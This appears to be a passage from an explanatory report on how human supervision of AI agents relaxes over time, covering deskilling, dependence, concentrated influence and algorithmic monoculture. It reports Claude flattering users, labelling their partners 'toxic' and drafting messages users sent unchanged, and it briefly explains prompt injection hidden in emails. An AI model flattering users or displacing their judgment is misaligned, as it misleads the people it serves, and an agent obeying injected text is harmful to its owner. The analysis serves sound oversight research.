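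The way Anthropic counts interruptions also affects the comparison between beginners and experienced users. Someone who approves each action can refuse it at the prompt and has little need to interrupt, whereas under auto-approval, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent. Auto-approved turns may also contain more actions. Suppose, with invented counts, that a beginner's turn had 5 actions and an experienced user's had 20. Interruption rates of 5% and 9% per turn would then mean one interruption per 100 actions for the beginner and about one per 222 for the experienced user. The rate per action could therefore fall while the rate per turn rises.

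Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the growth in auto-approval may just be people adjusting a default setting that never suited them. Another possibility is that heavy users were more willing to auto-approve from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day.

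A second set of data covers software that other companies have built on Anthropic's models. People had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. That is a good reason for the difference, but people are still less involved in work where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

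To tell whether experienced users have relaxed their standards or become better at supervising, researchers need data on the errors users miss as well as on how often they approve or interrupt. They could plant known faults in an agent's actions, some trivial and some serious, and record which ones users catch before any damage is done. If experienced users supervise better, they should catch at least as many serious faults as beginners do and interrupt mostly when an action is risky, whereas relaxed standards would lead them to miss more serious faults. The study would need to follow the same people over time, on tasks of similar difficulty. It should also plant faults in actions that require approval, since a beginner can click through a prompt without reading it.

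### Asking people what is acceptable

Behaviour is only an indirect sign of someone's standards. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) asked about standards directly in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveying students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over about six months. Between the first and third surveys, the share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, and the share who used it for regular work from 19% to 65%. If people's standards follow their practice, acceptance should have risen too.

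| View | First survey (21 people) | Second (36) | Third (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private use is not cheating | 76% | 83% | 65% |
| Professional use is not cheating | 57% | 69% | 70% |
| Use in an academic thesis is cheating | 67% | 39% | 70% |

Only the answers about professional use fit that prediction. Disapproval of AI in theses fell steeply and then recovered, but the percentages come from samples of only 14, 14 and 16 people, so this may mean nothing. Some participants dropped out between surveys and others joined, so newcomers who didn't object could have caused the dip even if nobody changed their mind. The researchers describe the work as a pilot study. They ran no significance tests and had no comparison group, so the study is weak evidence either for or against normalisation.

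The share of respondents who used AI for difficult problems rose from 52% to 74%, while the share who felt able to check answers to such problems went from 86% to 91% and then fell to 68%. If people really are less able to check, some apparent successes will be failures that nobody noticed, and a clean record will be less trustworthy.

Hümmer and colleagues also report results for the hardest of four test problems, which asked participants to maximise a profit under constraints. In the third survey, 93.8% of those who rated ChatGPT's solution believed it was correct, but only 47.8% of answers were correct. These percentages seem to describe different groups, because only people who had used ChatGPT rated its solution, and the figures fit 15 of 16 people and 11 of 23. The gap therefore can't show how overconfident ChatGPT's users were.

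### When growing trust is reasonable

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI. Willison (2025), a software developer, summarises the argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Organisations that ignore safety protocols without consequence start to build that attitude into their culture, which can work well until it suddenly fails. Willison connects this with prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as an email. He asks whether anyone will care about the danger before an attack causes enough economic harm to make headlines.

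The 3/n calculation is of limited use for prompt injection, because the failure rate depends on what an attacker does. An agent that has handled 10,000 harmless emails has not shown that it can resist a malicious one. An attacker can also wait until the agent has access to something worth stealing, and the agent's owner might grant that access because of its long clean record.

However, it is rational to trust a reliable tool more over time. Someone who still checked a calculator by hand after years of correct answers would be wasting effort. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people responding to a better tool, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

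A simple comparison of costs shows how far the reply goes. If a check reliably catches failures, it is worth making as long as

p·L > c

where L is the cost of a failure and c the cost of a check. Suppose that checking an appointment reminder costs $2 and a bad reminder costs $100. Checking then pays only if more than 2% of reminders are bad. After 150 clean runs the upper bound is 2%, so the team has a good case for stopping. But if a bad answer to a complaint could cost $10,000, checking pays at any failure rate above 0.02%. The team would need 15,000 clean runs to make the same case for complaints, and the reminders would not count towards them.

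## Dependency: lost skills and the cost of doing without the system

Suppose the messaging team decides that it relaxed its checks too far and wants people to answer complaints again. It can change the policy in an afternoon, but if the system has written every answer for two years, the team can't stop depending on it that quickly. Older staff may be out of practice, newer staff may never have learned how to calm an angry customer, and there may be too few people to handle the volume.

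### Reliance, overreliance and dependency

Reliance means acting on a system's output or handing it a task. It is often sensible, as when someone follows a navigation app's correct directions and arrives sooner. Overreliance means relying on a system beyond what it can do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. The paper treats overreliance as a failure of judgment in a single instance, and uses "overdependence" for a lasting pattern in which people substitute a system for their own judgment and learning. Each can occur without the other. For example, a person who accepts only correct answers never overrelies, but may still forget how to find those answers alone.

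Dependency on an AI system shows when the system is unavailable. Suppose a translator manages ten pages a day with the system and six without it. If they managed eight before adopting it, they have lost some of their own ability. If they managed six, their ability is intact, but they could still be dependent on the system if their clients now set deadlines that require ten pages a day.

### How skill depends on practice

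People keep a skill by using it, and an AI system can take away the occasions for using it. Let K be a person's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and p the share of cases they still do themselves. Each month, skill changes by

r·p·(1 − K) − f·K

The first term is learning: r is the learning rate, and 1 − K is the room left for improvement. The second term is forgetting, at a rate f. Skill settles where the two are equal, at

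K* = r·p/(r·p + f)

The following illustrative figures use invented rates, r = 0.2 and f = 0.05, and start from the level of someone who has always done every case.

| Share of cases done unaided | After 3 months | After 12 months | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A quarter | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| A twentieth | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Handing over the first three-quarters of the work eventually lowers skill by 0.30 points, and handing over another fifth lowers it by a further 0.33. The last few cases people still handle themselves are therefore the most valuable as practice, which is a reason for regular sessions without the system. As with effects that fade slowly, a three-month study would miss most of these losses.

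In this model, a person whose skill has dropped to 0.17 recovers to 0.69 after six months of doing every case. A beginner who starts from zero reaches 0.77 in a year by doing every case, but only 0.09 by doing a twentieth of them. The beginner who does a twentieth never acquired the skill, so their low level is not deskilling, which is the loss of a skill through lack of practice.

The equation is heavily simplified. It assumes that people learn nothing from cases they do with AI, and it keeps p fixed, although someone whose skill has declined will probably hand more cases to the AI. Simulations can include that feedback.

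### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large intestine with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tools raised this rate from 36.7% to 44.7% across 44 randomised trials.

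In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who were used to working with an AI tool performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced the tool in late 2021, as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the tool arrived and 648 in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

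The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, names this increase in workload as a possible cause of the decline. If so, hurried doctors would have spent less time inspecting the bowel, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on inspection times.

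Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with AI, which is also below the 28.4% from before the tool was introduced. Perhaps the doctors' skill had declined and the tool made up only part of the loss. Or a change in patients or workload may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

Detection fell most where it had been highest. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at the better centres could reflect regression to the mean, the tendency for more ordinary results to follow unusually good ones.

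Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) summarise published criticism of the study in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. One criticism is that a loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy. This criticism is weaker than the others, because the number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20%, and narrowly missed significance. The detection rate fell by almost the same proportion. Detection of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not decline at all, but the doctors found only about 90 in the two periods together, too few to show a modest change.

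Even if AI caused the fall, it probably did not do so by reducing practice. The doctors did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first, and had almost 28 years' experience on average. With the invented rates used above, an 18% cut in practice would eventually lower skill from 0.80 to 0.77. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. Such a lapse of attention could both appear and disappear within weeks.

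In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) compared doctors' performance before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial was prospective, meaning they planned it before collecting the data. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics carried out 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure is a substitute for the adenoma rate and needs no laboratory analysis.

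| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI.

For the experienced doctors, who are more comparable to the Polish ones, the data are consistent with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. That range excludes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. These doctors also did no better with the tool, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it much. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations after the tool was removed.

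The two studies need not conflict. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the tool. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline even while doctors were still using AI. This is evidence against even a temporary effect, although the doctors' general improvement over the three years could have masked one.

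### What the experiments measured

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence of cause than the Polish study, but most of them last about an hour or less. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three with 1,222 people in total. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems, and some had an AI assistant in a sidebar that already held the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The third experiment followed the same plan with reading comprehension. The results on the final problems were:

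| Experiment (people analysed) | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, revised design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who could not solve easy problems, but weak participants in the AI group could use the assistant's answers to avoid being excluded. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the assistant appeared, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

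Skipping a problem carried no penalty, and pay did not depend on correct answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence. In each experiment, the extra skipping could explain at most about half of the gap in solved problems. The rest came from wrong answers. One explanation the researchers offer is that working alone seems slower and harder once an assistant has finished several tasks in seconds, which resembles normalisation within a single person.

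In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the assistant, so this gap may reflect existing differences between them. Those who reported not using it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, a difference the assistant can hardly have caused.

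The participants used AI for 10 to 15 minutes and took the test immediately afterwards. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether it would grow with daily use.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on learning in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. On a 27-point quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower, which the paper reports as a 17% gap. The gap was widest in debugging, or finding and fixing faults. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them on their own. The assisted programmers were not significantly faster, partly because some spent many minutes composing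 questions.

Scores varied widely with how people used the AI assistant. Twelve people relied on it to write or debug their code, and they averaged between 24% and 39%, depending on their pattern of use. Another twelve, who asked it about concepts or had it explain the code, averaged between 65% and 86%. Again, people chose their own approach, and the groups are tiny.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) adds a delayed test. Students who worked without AI did better on a retention quiz both straight after the session and later. In the first quiz, 24% of the 29 AI users could not recall a single line of code, and this rose to 41% in the later one. Among the 26 students who worked without AI, it was 4% both times. The AI users also spent less time on the tasks (16.4 minutes on average, against 24.1), which may explain part of the difference. Remembering a line of code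 is also a rather narrow measure of the ability to program.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 124 people solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order. Everyone first worked alone. Then, for 20 minutes, some participants could spend a small number of points to have a simulated assistant reveal the position of one object. Everyone then worked alone again. Between the first and last rounds, speed rose by 1.95 correct objects a minute among people who had no assistant, by 1.66 among those who needed more points to get help, and by 1.32 among those who needed fewer. The evidence for a difference between the group that needed fewer points and the group with no assistant is weak (p < 0.10 in a one-sided test). The time people spent on a puzzle before asking for help predicted their improvement, but the number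 of requests did not. The link with time is only an association, because the study did not assign people to think for longer.

The studies differ most in when people had to do without AI:

| Study | When people worked without AI | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | On some days, while using AI on others | Below their own earlier level |
| Pedersen and colleagues | After the tool had gone | No clear change |
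| Liu and colleagues | Minutes after losing the assistant | Below the control group |
| Shen and Tamkin | Straight after the task | Learned less |
| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | Straight after, and again later | Learned less, both times |
| Wu and colleagues | After a short break | Improved, perhaps by less |

None of these studies shows people losing an established skill and still lacking it long after they stopped using AI. The delayed quiz comes closest to showing a lasting effect, but it concerns material the students never learned. Liu and colleagues found a short-lived after-effect, and the Polish result may be another if AI caused it.

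### Emotional dependence

A person can also depend on a system without losing any skills, if giving it up would distress them. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied this in the four-week trial that also measured loneliness (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open conversation. A questionnaire measured emotional dependence from 1 to 5, based on how much participants felt they needed the chatbot and how much separation from it upset them.

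Dependence was low after the first week, averaging 1.45. People who chose to talk for longer each day were more dependent at the end, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. As with loneliness, though, longer use could have caused the dependence or resulted from it. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one creates more dependence than not using one.

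The first version of the report linked voice with less dependence than text among people who spent the same amount of time talking to the chatbot. But the type of chatbot affected how long people talked (4.4 minutes a day by text and 6.2 with the more expressive voice), so comparing only people with equal use undoes some of the benefit of randomisation. The link was not significant in the updated report.

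The trial also didn't test what happened when people lost access to the chatbot. The companion-chatbot trial with a four-week follow-up came closer to testing this, and most of its participants had stopped using the chatbot by then. Three weeks of assigned use had apparently left few of them unable to do without it, though people who seek out a companion chatbot on their own may react differently.

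### When an organisation cannot go back

An organisation can become dependent even if each person in it stays as skilled as before. For example, a claims office might have 50 people who each handle 20 claims a day. It adopts an AI system, dismisses nobody, and leaves posts empty when people retire, until 20 remain. If the system fails, they can handle 400 claims a day, 40% of the old volume. If lack of practice has also slowed them to 15 claims each, the figure drops to 30%.

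These percentages describe part of the office's fallback capacity, meaning what it could still do without the system, and how soon. An office that can handle 400 claims on the first morning has more fallback capacity than one that must first spend a month reconstructing the old procedure. Since adopting the system, the office may have merged two departments, stopped recording details that only human assessors needed, or promised customers an answer within the hour. Each change makes sense while the system works but makes its loss harder to handle. Ibrahim and colleagues list medical departments restructuring their work around AI as a possible long-term effect of overreliance, but they do not measure how often this happens.

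Switching cost is what an organisation must spend or give up to change supplier or return to manual work. It includes moving data, retraining staff, rewriting procedures and losing output in the meantime. Suppose an office pays $100,000 a year and an equally good rival charges $80,000. If switching costs $90,000, the move would take four and a half years to pay for itself. The office may well stay, which gives its supplier room to raise the price further. Every record in the supplier's own format and every employee who has used only its product adds to the cost of leaving.

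An office can have good fallback capacity and still face a high switching cost, for example if its staff are well practised in doing the work manually but ten years of its records are in one supplier's format. Another office may be able to change supplier in a day but have nobody who could do the work without AI. A second supplier protects that office if the first one fails, but not if a court or regulator stops the office from using AI for claims at all.

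The Norwegian colonoscopy trial also measured how doctors performed after the tool was withdrawn. Across all 13 doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 29.7% before the tool, 31.5% with it and 30.0% after its removal. By this measure, the clinics lost no ability to work without the tool. But the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The researchers had planned the withdrawal, the same doctors stayed throughout, and the tool had only added marks to a screen that the doctors were watching anyway. An office that has lost 30 of its 50 people would find it much harder to do without its system.

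Ordinary performance data do not show whether an organisation's staff are getting worse at working without the system, because they measure people and system together. In the logic-puzzle study, forecasts of unaided performance based on how well people did while help was available were on average too high for those who had used it and too low for those who had not. An organisation can only find out how well it would do alone by switching the system off for a while and measuring the results.

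*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar gap in the evidence across whole economies. Usage data cover enormous numbers of people, but they show people applying skills they already have, not whether the next generation is acquiring them. Controlled studies observe learning, but only on a small scale. The paper states that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. AI researchers have hardly looked for such an effect. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling, although a keyword search can miss work that uses other terms.

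### When losing a skill does no harm

People have always given up skills that tools made unnecessary, and mostly they were right to. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite a review of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. The second result is weaker evidence, because people whose memory is failing may give up their devices. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) accept that a programmer who can no longer write code alone may be no worse off if the programmer and the AI together do better than the programmer used to. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions or form their own values, a problem that grows if many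 people delegate such judgments to the same few systems.

Whether a lost skill matters depends on what else people need it for, most obviously noticing the system's errors. A calculator is almost never wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models are not this reliable, and that the abilities they replace, such as critical reasoning, are also the ones people use to judge a model's answers. Buijsman and colleagues add that other complex machines tend to have known signs of failure. For instance, a radiographer can see when a patient has moved during a scan. An AI system may give a wrong answer that sounds fully confident, which leaves the user's own knowledge as the main protection.

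Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging, the skill programmers need to find faults in AI-written code, so programming may not be a harmless case after all. Buijsman and colleagues also cite a study in which auditors who had worked mainly with audit support systems did worse on audit tasks than others with similar experience. Reviewers who lose competence in this way weaken oversight, even if they still approve every decision.

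As systems make fewer errors, this reason for keeping a skill becomes less pressing. But even a system that never makes a mistake can be unavailable, and some people will then need the skill sooner than others. A payroll department may have a few weeks to relearn its old routine, whereas a pilot has to take over at once. According to Margondai and colleagues, research on aviation found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A crew needs those abilities when the automation stops working, and testing whether pilots can still fly by hand would not reveal the decline.

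People may also need a skill to train their successors. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers about how they learn. In 12 of 13 accounts, the juniors no longer asked senior colleagues about syntax, libraries or implementation, because AI answered those questions. They still asked them about project conventions, business rules and system design. This could be an improvement, since it leaves seniors more time for questions that AI is less able to answer, and one developer described the AI as a personal tutor. But most participants said they learned less deeply this way than through reading and trial and error.

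These are the impressions of a few people, but they suggest a loss that tests of individual workers would miss. A senior developer who can spot a flaw in AI-written code probably learned how by writing and fixing code for years. If junior developers never get that practice, the firm will lose the ability when the senior developer retires, even though no individual became less skilled.

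## Concentration of influence: many decisions shaped by few systems

Before AI assistants, junior developers at a thousand firms asked a thousand senior colleagues, who gave varied and partly contradictory answers. If those juniors now ask the same three or four AI systems, a coding pattern that recurs in one system's answers can turn up in the code of hundreds of firms. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if each answer is good advice.

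Influence becomes concentrated when many people defer to the same few assistants, accepting their judgment in place of their own. The tendencies those assistants share then appear across society. The share of decisions a system shapes is the share on which people consult it multiplied by how often they follow its advice, so it is zero if nobody follows the advice. If people consult AI on 40% of some kind of decision, follow the advice half the time and take 60% of their questions to one system, that system shapes 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12% of all such decisions.

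As AI's share of influence grows, the share that comes from other people shrinks. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) call this "reduced human social influence" and include influence that reaches us through friends of friends. They offer it as a hypothesis for others to test and do not measure it.

### How far people defer to assistants

The first large-scale evidence on deference comes from Sharma and colleagues, who rated 1.5 million Claude conversations for three ways in which an assistant might displace a user's own judgment. One AI model discarded conversations where this could hardly happen, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from none to severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

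| Potential distortion | What might happen | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The user comes to believe something false | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | The assistant's moral judgment replaces the user's | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user acts against their own values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion is the rarest kind at the severe level and the most common at the other two. In severe cases, the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life, while in moderate cases the user regularly asks what to do about some significant decisions. The moderate cases probably matter more for concentration of influence, because 100 million conversations a day would include almost 900,000 of them and about 17,000 severe ones.

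These rates, like the study's figures on distorted beliefs, measure the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this with doctors, who control access to medicines and shape what patients understand about their own health. That creates the same potential for harm, even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest. The researchers usually couldn't tell from a single transcript whether the user followed the advice, ignored it or also asked a friend. They found signs of actual action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, typically a user who had sent a message drafted by Claude and regretted it.

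The study also rated four amplifying factors, which might make distortions more likely but are not distortions themselves. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe attachment to the assistant in 1 in 1,200, and severe dependency on it in 1 in 2,500. Authority projection, in which users place the assistant above themselves, was the rarest at 1 in 3,900. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions. Both potential and actual distortion generally became more common as each factor became more severe. Part of this link may come from the definitions, because a remark such as "you know better than me" counts as authority projection and is also a sign that the user is handing over a judgment.

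Reality distortion came most often from flattery, with Claude confirming what users already believed and rarely inventing anything. This alone does not make people more alike, because an assistant that confirms each person's different suspicions leaves them as far apart as before. The other two kinds of distortion are more likely to spread one system's tendencies. When users asked for moral verdicts on their partners, Claude called those partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes told users to leave. Other users asked for complete messages to partners and relatives and seemed to send them unchanged. An assistant that does this for millions of people gives them all the same idea of what counts as abuse, or of how to end a relationship.

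The researchers rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the rise continued over several months. A shift towards riskier topics cannot fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within those topics.

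However, the mix of conversations that people rate may have changed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations show potential for distortion and another 300 are complaints about simple failures. If a better model eliminates those failures, 700 rated conversations remain, and the share with potential for distortion rises from 5% to about 7% even though the number is still 50.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Approval fell below average where there were signs, often including regret, that users' value judgments or actions had actually been distorted. Approval stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still held it.

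Developers use such ratings to train preference models, which predict the answers people will favour and help shape the next assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested one with 360 artificial prompts, chosen because they tended to elicit answers that take over the user's judgment. Claude produced 32 answers to each prompt, and the preference model selected the best from larger and larger subsets. The share of selected answers that took over the user's judgment hardly changed as the subsets grew, which suggests that the model neither rewarded nor penalised them much. Training an assistant with this preference model would therefore probably not have removed the behaviour, though the AI grader that classified the answers was not very consistent.

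### One model, many employers

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make the same errors. If five employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants and their errors are independent, a qualified applicant has a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.1⁵) of being rejected by all five. If they all use one model that makes the same mistakes for every employer, the chance is 1 in 10. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so auditing each employer separately would not reveal the difference.

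A shared model can also lower the overall quality of decisions, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for two firms that hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire takes the next candidate from a ranking with the same mistakes the first firm relied on, whereas its own evaluators would have ranked the candidates independently.

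Because a fresh look has value, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm will switch to it only if it is somewhat more accurate than the firm's human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider the accuracy at which such a firm would do equally well with either method. At that accuracy, each firm does as well when both use the algorithm as when it alone keeps human evaluators. But a firm with human evaluators does better when its competitor uses them too, because a less accurate competitor more often leaves a good candidate behind. Both firms would therefore hire better people if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm will choose it whatever the other does, and both will still be worse off than before it existed.

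The proof relies on two assumptions about ranking errors and shows that such a loss is possible, not that it is common. An algorithm that ranked every candidate correctly would give the two firms the two best people. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets.

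*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million real applications to 156 clients of pymetrics, a company whose models recommend or reject people based on how they play short online games. Of people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If every position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, only about 3% would have had no recommendation. When the researchers used each position's own rejection rate instead of the average, they still found that more people were rejected from every position they applied for than chance would produce. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation.

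Some of this overlap has little to do with merit. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect almost a year of applications. Different employers also shared 42 of the models, though few people applied to two employers that used the same model.

The rest of the overlap may reflect real differences in applicants' ability rather than error, since careful interviewers working independently would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues support their comparison with an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejection by every employer was about as common in that experiment as chance predicts. But those researchers had made the applications equally appealing, which left few weak candidates for employers to agree on rejecting.

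Bommasani and colleagues also had 495 pymetrics models score 939 of the applicants. Each applicant received at least 52 recommendations, so none was rejected by every model. However, applicants would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs. In the example of the five employers, nearly every qualified applicant finds work when errors are independent, but only if the employers can hire everyone they do not reject. If there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten people will go without, however the firms rank them. Under a shared ranking, the runner-up at one firm is first in line at the next. Monoculture may still change who goes without. Hedden and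 Raghavan describe models in which it raises, lowers or does not change the chance that a whole social group is excluded.

Their reply is strongest for a single round of hiring. If firms keep one ranking for years, the same ten people may go without a job every time, whereas several rankings would spread the bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan note that firms regularly experiment with their algorithms, which would weaken this effect.

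Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated both situations with real résumés in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In the first simulation, 20 firms used language models to rank applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. When each firm picked its model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. The figure would be 0.3% if firms chose interviewees at random, and 75% if they all used the same model.

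In the second, each firm could hire only one person, and a shared model had some advantages for applicants. Those who found work got jobs they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could choose. People who could send out many applications also gained less from doing so. Sending thirty applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chances, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms ranked applicants at random. The single shared model was the worst of the language-model arrangements for firms, because they more often missed the applicants whom human raters had scored highest.

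### Different models, similar mistakes

Buying from different suppliers helps less if their models make the same mistakes. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both are wrong 10% of the time, they are wrong together in 1% of cases when ρ is 0, in 3.7% when it is 0.3 and in 10% when it is 1.

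*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study how often two models accept the same false claim. It compares 15 models from five families, reading their verdicts from their internal activations. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the activations, pairs from different families shared slightly more false claims than same-family pairs (8.9% against 8.4%). A buyer who wants fewer shared mistakes may therefore gain more from choosing accurate models than from choosing models with different origins.

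More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. Agreement was higher between accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same developer. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement may come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common.

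Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. But 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model. The models may also have given different wrong answers, but someone who consulted all 67 about one of those problems would not have found the accepted answer.

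The loss of independence can also be expressed as a number of votes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)·φ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a φ of 0.39 among nine AI models judging the same items, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.

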